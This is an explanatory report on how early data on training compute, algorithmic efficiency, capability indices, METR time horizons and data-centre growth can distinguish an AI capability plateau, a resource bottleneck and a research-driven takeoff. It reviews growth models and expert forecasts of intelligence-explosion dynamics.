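# Telling an AI capability plateau, a bottleneck and a takeoff apart from early signals

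## The three regimes and the measures used to watch them

The capabilities of AI systems have grown fast for more than a decade. Much planning depends on whether they keep growing this fast, because governments write safety rules for models that do not exist yet and companies order chips and power years ahead. Planners usually sort possible futures by the speed of progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

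It is hard to tell early on which of these futures has begun. If the best test scores barely move for six months, laboratories may be getting smaller gains from each new model, or they may have plenty of ideas but be waiting for chips. The tests may also be too easy to show further progress, the strongest model may be unreleased, or this may just be a gap between releases. A sudden jump in scores is about as ambiguous, because a new training technique that lifts every model only once can look, from outside, a lot like the first months of a lasting rise.

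The right response depends on which regime AI is in. If each unit of effort yields less progress, another data centre is a poor investment and a new research idea is very valuable. If chips are short, the slowdown will end when they arrive, so a regulator who relaxes in the meantime has misjudged the slowdown. If AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them, people have less time to prepare than the old trend suggests.

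### Plateau, bottleneck, takeoff and the baseline trend

Some rough bookkeeping helps to keep the causes apart:

capability growth = growth of inputs × capability gained per unit of input growth

The inputs are whatever goes into making better models, such as chips, power, data, experiments and research labour. Either factor on the right can shrink, and the two cases should have different names.

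In a *plateau*, capability growth slows even though inputs keep growing, because each unit of input adds less capability than before. Capability can still rise during a plateau, but more slowly.

In a *bottleneck*, capability growth slows because some needed input grows more slowly, though each unit of input still adds as much capability as before. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, describes one way this could happen. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, which is possible because others still use most of the world's AI chips. Within a few years the two companies may hold a much larger share. Their computing power could then grow only about as fast as total chip production, and capability growth could slow with it, even if researchers used each chip as well as ever.

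People often conflate plateaus and bottlenecks. The think tank CFG has a scenario called "Plateau" in which AI "runs out of steam, long before it runs out of scale", which is a plateau in the strict sense. But the same scenario also has a "data wall" limiting progress, and a shortage of data is a bottleneck. The difference matters because new data would fix the bottleneck but might do little for the plateau.

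In a *takeoff*, capability grows at an increasing rate because AI systems speed up the research that improves them. AI labour becomes an input to that research, and better models supply more of it. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

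The hardest part of that definition to meet is "keeps rising". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the process as a feedback loop in which automating the research gives an initial speed-up whether or not the loop is strong. If the loop is weak, progress may slow down again. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the loop's inputs more than doubles its output, because then the next round has more than twice as much to work with and finishes sooner than the last. A laboratory could therefore work much faster thanks to AI and still not be in a takeoff. When new evidence of faster progress came out in November 2026, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect that progress would then sustain its own acceleration.

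The fourth hypothesis, the *baseline trend*, is that progress continues at its recent rate. Every test needs it, because "slower" and "faster" are meaningless without a baseline to compare against. "Recent" also needs dates, because a different starting date can give a different baseline.

### Four kinds of data

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its answers to a huge body of examples, and every adjustment takes multiplications and additions. Outsiders can often estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Epoch AI put the largest training run known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also estimates that compute for frontier language models, those among the most capable at the time they are made, has grown roughly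 fivefold a year since 2020. Compute is an input, so a rise in it shows that developers are spending more but not how much more capable their models become.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. Researchers usually state its improvement as a yearly factor. If developers can match this year's model next year with a third of the operations, efficiency has improved threefold. Researchers can't count efficiency directly, as they can chips, so they infer it by comparing models that perform alike but took different amounts of compute.

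Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*. In March 2025 Forethought wrote that effective training compute had recently been doubling about every three months, or growing about 16-fold a year. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, efficiency would have to grow about threefold to account for the rest. Efficiency is hard to classify because it is both an output of research and an input to the next model. This dual role also makes it very important for a takeoff, because AI systems that do research can raise efficiency without anyone building a new chip factory.

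A *capability index* is one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is *saturated* and no longer separates a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. They propose a statistical framework that puts the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale, so that two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through the other models and benchmarks that connect them.

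The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. On Epoch AI's scale, the first GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores about 162. The points have no natural unit, and only the differences between models carry information, so a score of 150 is not "a quarter better" than 120.

The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Finding and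 fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. The best models of early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone. A model that succeeds at a task is typically several times faster than a person. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, with precise instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can do everything a person can do in two hours.

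### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Epoch AI's records of training compute go back to a small vision network from May 2010, which took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train. Grok 4 took more than a trillion times as many. On a chart with a linear scale that included Grok 4, the 2010 network and most models from the following decade would be indistinguishable from zero.

A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal distances to equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 takes up as much height as the step from 10 to 100. Anything that multiplies by a constant factor g every year then becomes a straight line, since

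C(t) = C₀ · gᵗ implies log C(t) = log C₀ + t · log g

and the slope of that line is log g. So a straight line on such a plot is already exponential growth. Someone who looks at it and sees "no acceleration" is right only in the sense that the yearly factor has not changed; the amount added each year is bigger than the year before. Growth that outpaces an exponential bends the line upward, and growth that falls short of one bends it down.

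The *doubling time* is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth, and it carries the same information as the slope. If the quantity grows by a factor of g a year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g. A factor of five a year gives 0.43 years, or a little over five months. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. They added that the trend may have sped up in 2024, so the choice of baseline matters. A doubling time of four months would be a clear acceleration compared with the whole period from 2019, but might be no change at all from a baseline that begins in 2024.

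Analysts plot index scores on an ordinary axis because the scores have tended to rise by a roughly constant number of points each year, while compute has grown by a roughly constant factor. Time horizons need a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the horizon before fitting any curve, so an exponential curve through those logged values would mean double-exponential growth in the horizon itself. This is easy to miss when comparing claims about "exponential" progress from different charts.

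Using this scale also means assuming that equal multiples are equally big steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the bends in a time-horizon plot could therefore be caused by the choice of scale.

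### Level, rate and change of rate

Suppose a capability score is 100, 110, 120 and 126 at the end of four successive years. The *level* is now 126, the highest so far. The *rate* is the gain per year, which was 10, 10 and then 6. The *change of rate* was zero and then −4. A headline about the most capable model yet describes the level, and it can be true in any regime as long as progress has not stopped completely. The claim that "AI is still improving" describes the rate, but is hardly more informative.

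Chip sales are a real example of this distinction. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock of chips and the quarterly additions to it are both rising, but the growth rate of those additions has dropped by more than half.

All three regimes are claims about the change of rate, and so is the baseline trend, which puts it at zero. In the invented example, suppose that inputs had been doubling twice a year and that each doubling was worth 5 points. The fourth year could then go like this:

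| Hypothesis | Doublings of inputs | Points per doubling | Points gained | Change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trend | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Plateau | 2 | 3 | 6 | −4 |
| Bottleneck | 1.2 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Takeoff | 2.6, with AI labour among the inputs | 5 | 13 | +3, with further rises in later years |

A plateau and a bottleneck produce the same scores, so nobody can tell them apart from scores alone. They differ in compute and efficiency, the first two columns, which is the reason to collect data on both.

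In the takeoff row, a single year at +3 could also come from a one-time jump in level, after which the rate returns to 10 a year, or from a lasting increase in the rate to 13 a year. Both can happen together. Epoch AI found a jump and a steeper trend around the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. These models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. Neither change is a takeoff unless the rate keeps rising and AI's own contribution to research drives the rise.

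### The position in December 2026

AI capabilities are growing rapidly on tasks whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are further behind on work that calls for judgement, and trends there are harder to establish. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. There is evidence of acceleration at one laboratory, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there was about twice its earlier rate. Google DeepMind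 reported no significant speed-up of its own in October. However, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview covered on 29 November by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

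## What each regime predicts

A small model is enough to show how the regimes differ. It assumes that a capability index I rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute:

I = a + b · ln(C × A)

Here C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and b is the number of points the index gains whenever effective compute grows 2.718-fold, which is one unit on the natural-log scale. The constant a just sets the zero of the scale. If compute grows by a factor of G_C over a year and efficiency by a factor of G_A, the index gains

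ΔI = b · (ln G_C + ln G_A)

The assumption has held up reasonably well so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that capability has looked close to log-linear in training compute across many orders of magnitude. It estimates b from Epoch AI's data at roughly 6.5 points on the ECI, or about 4.5 points per doubling of compute.

### One slowdown, two causes

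Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and the index gains 15 points a year. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Effective compute then grows 12-fold, so b = 15 / ln 12, or about 6.04. The next year could go in any of these ways:

| Case | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Points per log unit (b) | Index gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trend | 4× | 3× | 6.04 | 15.0 |
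| Bottleneck | 2× | 1.73× | 6.04 | 7.5 |
| Plateau | 4× | 3× | 3.02 | 7.5 |
| Faster software progress | 4× | 9× | 6.04 | 21.6 |

In the bottleneck, compute and efficiency grow half as fast on the log scale, so each yearly growth factor falls to its square root. In the plateau, both keep growing at their earlier rates, but the same growth raises the index by half as many points. The index gains 7.5 points in both regimes, which differ only in the other columns.

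In the last row, the growth rate of efficiency doubles on the log scale. That would be a dramatic change inside a laboratory, but the index rises only 44% faster, because compute accounts for over half of the growth in effective compute and its growth has not sped up. For the index to rise twice as fast while compute grows as before, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year. A takeoff in software research may therefore look fairly modest on an index for a while.

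Compute and efficiency can slow down together in the bottleneck row because some algorithmic improvements only pay off in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is compute. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and if compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too. A fall in efficiency growth during a chip shortage is therefore only weak evidence that researchers have run out of ideas.

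A plateau can also begin in the research that produces efficiency gains. Efficiency growth could slow because laboratories have stopped adding researchers and experiments (a bottleneck) or because the same additions yield less (a plateau). Telling these apart requires data on research effort and a model of how effort turns into efficiency.

### The research feedback loop

A standard model from the economics of growth, which goes back to Charles Jones in 1995, has this form:

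dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

R is research effort, from people and AI systems together, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort gives only twice the progress. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With constant research effort and a positive β, growth slows as A rises, because the easy improvements are gone. Laboratories can offset this by adding effort. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two exponents fix how much effort that takes:

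r = λ / β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

This ratio r is the *returns to research*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If each doubling of efficiency halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, so that r > 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, even without more chips. If r = 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

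Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, and therefore 2 months, after which the same chips can run two such AIs. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs 3 papers and takes 1.5 months. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. Physical limits would prevent this, and r would fall towards zero as efficiency approached them.

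If there is no duplicated work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research takes one month. With r = 3, the next doublings take about 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The feedback in the second case is too weak to sustain itself, but efficiency still improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year. In a takeoff, successive doublings keep getting shorter.

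People still do a lot of the research, so an observer needs a version of the condition for partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three terms:

(returns to research) × (proportional rise in research effort per index point) × b > 1

They set the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With b = 6.5, one extra ECI point has to raise research output by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had multiplied their output about fourfold, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold increase is only 9% per point when spread over the 16 ECI points gained since February 2025.

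That is some evidence that the loop was below the threshold. But the figure is an average over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, so the most recent points could be worth more than 9% each. The returns term is also uncertain because it relies on algorithmic data from before 2024.

### How strong the returns are

Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. It starts by comparing how fast efficiency and the number of researchers have grown in several fields. The median estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Forethought then allows for improvements that training efficiency misses, such as better use of a model after training. It lowers the range to 0.5–2 to account for a fixed supply of chips, whereas the historical gains all came while researchers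 had more and more computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a single r leaves out a second requirement. A million weak AI researchers may not match one good one, so it matters how many kinds of research task AI can do, as well as how efficiently it does them. Tadepalli models separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do. If AI can do more kinds of task but runs no more efficiently, the same chips have to cover more work, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

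The central estimate of returns for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while laboratories' staff has grown about 2.4-fold. For the range of tasks, Tadepalli uses the time horizon. Given the distribution of METR's task lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli removes the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra compute and gets returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

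Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. Efficiency has the lower returns of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than the other five inputs combined. Efficiency is therefore the most useful input to measure better, and existing estimates disagree about it more than about any other input.

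Central estimates fall on both sides of 1, so nobody can yet tell from historical data whether the loop would sustain itself. Tadepalli's model also omits the compute that researchers use for experiments, the subject of the biggest dispute about takeoff.

### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

AI research requires both thought and experiments, and experiments require chips. If AI systems supply much more cognitive labour while the number of chips stays fixed, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can substitute for compute.

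Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is the percentage by which an organisation shifts its mix from labour towards compute when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it into a formula for research effort:

R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

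K is research compute, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The condition for a software explosion depends on σ:

- If σ > 1, labour can stand in for compute, and the condition is the familiar r > 1.
- If σ = 1, extra labour still helps, but less, and r has to exceed 1/(1−γ).
- If σ < 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break. An explosion then needs a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances.

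Whitfill and Wu find the last of these fairly implausible, because then even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually set off an explosion.

The ceiling is easy to calculate. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× |
| 0.71 | about 6× |
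| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | about 1,000× |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

The sceptical case starts from estimates for the rest of the economy. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress only five or six times faster, and diminishing returns would then gradually eliminate the speed-up. Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure to argue that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

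Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show that the loop can fail without a hard ceiling. They assume σ = 1 and a compute weight of about two thirds. Doubling labour then raises research effort by only about 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26), which cuts effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt the manufacturing comparison. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can save compute by running smaller experiments or stopping them once the answer is clear, and a washing machine factory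 has no good equivalent. Forethought also considers the ceilings implied by the estimates implausibly low, because abundant AI labour could find many such savings. A sceptic can still accept a low ceiling, though, and nobody has data from anywhere near it.

A stronger reply is that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows along with the labour. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and the number of those stays fixed. Forethought thinks this argument wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could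 run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is evidence against the claim that near-frontier experiments strictly limit progress, but total compute grew very fast throughout that decade, so it can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Researchers and commentators also disagree about how large an experiment has to be to teach anything about frontier models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. A reader's reply on LessWrong points out that researchers originally discovered the three largest advances Josephson discusses at tiny scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each took the equivalent of roughly an hour on a single modern chip, about seven orders of magnitude less compute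 than a frontier training run. Both claims may be right if finding an idea takes little compute but confirming that it works at scale takes a lot. Compute would then mostly limit confirmation, and better ways of extrapolating from small runs would be very useful.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024 to check how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gave σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without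 extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. It also thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and values in that range give nearly the same predictions until total cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. If that is right, the first year or so of a takeoff would look much the same whether or not compute eventually stopped it.

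### A measurable fast regime

"Takeoff" is hard to bet on unless someone defines how fast progress must be to count. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gives one definition, a "3X acceleration", which occurs if, before 2029, effective compute grows by as large a factor within some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The definition compares a later model with an earlier one by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so METR imagines a panel of experts who would judge whether two models perform equally well based on their relative economic value.

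In the illustrative model above, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A 3X acceleration would raise that to 1,728-fold (12³), and the index would gain 45 points a year instead of 15. If physical compute still grew only 4-fold a year, efficiency would have to improve 432-fold a year. A doubled pace of progress, such as METR estimated at Anthropic in October 2026, would fall short of a 3X acceleration unless the pace had already risen well above its 2018–2024 average before doubling.

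METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to 8 experts in AI or AI forecasting and to 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting other topics. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training were most likely to speed up, and that a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

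METR also asked how certain test results would change the answers. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, with nearly all of the change coming from the superforecasters. Neither group thought that beating people on day-long research tasks would be strong evidence, since many of them expected that by 2027 anyway. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group would consider a 3X acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

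The sample is very small, and participants answered before August 2025, so these numbers are more useful as a record of what would change people's minds than as current odds. They also cover the whole route to a takeoff, including whether AI automates research in time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that full automation has already set off an explosion, and estimates a roughly 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

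### Signs to expect

A takeoff driven by software should appear first in efficiency, since a new model takes only about three months to train. Compute could then grow faster if AI also improves chip design or builds chip factories, but these feedback loops are slower because new chip designs take many months to reach data centres and new factories take years. Forethought gives rough odds of 50% that the software loop would accelerate on its own, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, so the loops it considers more likely to sustain themselves would also take longer to show up in the data.

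The most misleading pattern is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use the same amount of compute, and AI gets steadily better at optimising only one of them. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first, but even if that step eventually needs no compute, the total only halves. During the spurt, efficiency growth, research effort and AI's contribution all go up, as they would in a takeoff. Unlike in a takeoff, the time efficiency takes to double stops getting shorter once the other step uses most of the compute.

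The table below gives the expected change in each indicator relative to its baseline trend. A plus means higher, a minus lower, and a zero no change. An asterisk marks a cell where another regime can look the same. In this table, the bottleneck is assumed to be a chip shortage, which also limits experiments. A data shortage could leave compute growth on its baseline trend. The takeoff is assumed to be in its early, software-driven stage, and research effort includes AI labour. Counting only human researchers would make the gain per unit of input appear to rise during a takeoff. AI's share of research work can rise under any regime, because the extra AI labour may only make up for ideas getting harder to find.

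| | Index points per year | Growth of compute | Growth of efficiency | Growth of research effort | Gain per unit of input | AI's share of research work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or + |
| Plateau | − * | 0 * | 0 or − * | 0 | − | 0 or + * |
| Bottleneck | − * | − | − * | − | 0 * | 0 or + * |
| Takeoff | +, and still rising | 0 * | +, and still rising | + | 0 * | + * |

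## Reading the inputs: compute and algorithmic efficiency

To tell a plateau from a bottleneck, an observer has to find out whether the inputs are still growing as fast as before. Outsiders can usually estimate compute to within a factor of about two. Their estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much rougher, and a change in its growth rate could go unnoticed for years.

### The compute behind a model

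When a developer reveals which chips it used and for how long, the estimate takes one multiplication:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A hundred thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, somewhat fewer than it took to train Grok 4.

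Developers of frontier models often don't reveal this much. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. This is a sensible way to count large models, but using it to test for a plateau would be circular, because a model can't turn out to perform badly for its compute if analysts inferred that compute from its performance.

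Public estimates also lag for the largest models. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year later Epoch AI knew of no larger training run. At the usual growth rate of fivefold a year (90% range: four- to sixfold), someone should have finished a run about five times as large by then. Developers may have done so without disclosing it, or they may have spent the extra compute on experiments and serving customers. Either way, the total compute available to each laboratory is now a better guide than individual runs.

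### Tracking data centres

Much of that compute sits in large buildings that give off a lot of heat, so analysts can find and measure it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts learn of a site from news, permits or company statements, then confirm it on satellite images by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. Successive images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Companies often install enough diesel generators to cover a site's peak power, and the air-quality permits these generators need usually list their number and capacity.

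The analysts then count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its fans and size, using specifications for hundreds of products:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. To estimate chips from power, the analysts usually assume that a company installs chips about a quarter after buying them. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

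Some errors are larger. The analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling. Images also can't show who uses the chips or why construction has stopped. The second phase of the Wisconsin site paused in January 2025, and a power shortage would look the same from above as a change of plan. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

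There are few independent checks on Epoch AI's estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions one other satellite-based model, which the firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies but does not publish. Epoch AI's own series aren't independent of each other either. The world total behind the 46% figure comes from its chip-sales estimates, and its assumptions about the chips in most buildings come from its chip-ownership estimates, so one error could affect several series.

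### Growth rates, disclosed and inferred

| Measure | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's electrical power, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 3× | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's computing power, same period | about 4× | Inferred from its power |
| Largest single data centre, computing power, since August 2024 | 3.3× (doubling every 7 months) | Inferred from images, permits and company statements |
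| Largest single data centre, electrical power, since mid-2024 | 2.3× (doubling every 10 months) | Inferred in the same way |
| World's stock of AI computing power, 2022 to January 2026 | 3.3× | Inferred from chip makers' accounts and other reports |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Inferred in the same way |

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Estimates for the other laboratories have wide ranges, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind and 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025. If next year's estimate for Anthropic has an independent error of the same size, fourfold growth could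 be measured as anything from about 2.4-fold to 6.6-fold. A large slowdown at one laboratory could therefore go undetected for a year.

The quality of chip data also varies. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000 for Nvidia's main AI chips, but 216,000 to 535,000 for one of Google's. A note on the Huawei figures says not to take the ranges too literally.

Quarterly figures are also uneven. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new computing power has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same page also reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic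 and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is a useful cross-check, but the price of compute can change, so spending and computing power can grow at different rates.

Growth in the largest single site may be about to stall. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the record-holder from July, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. The next larger site on the list was one of 2.0 million in October 2027. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be around 4 million by then. But the list only includes sites already under construction, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site not yet listed could still fill some of the gap. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

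Training runs have also become longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that spends too long on one run will be using old chips and algorithms by the end. If runs stop getting longer, training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 even if chip supply keeps growing at the same pace, unless developers use more chips per run.

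### Power, chip parts and money

The power record has been doubling every ten months and the computing record every seven, so the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year. Better chips reduce the extra power needed, but the largest sites still need over twice as much power each year. Land that already has a large grid connection, permits and equipment is scarce. Anthropic has got around this scarcity partly by using five sites from several developers, who could build at the same time.

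High-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor are the parts of an AI chip most likely to run short. Memory made up 63% of AI chip component costs by early 2026, up from 52% two years before, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That might mean memory is scarce and expensive, but designers may also be putting more of it in each chip. Similarly, estimates of how much packaging chip designers use show a shortage only when compared with how much the factories can make.

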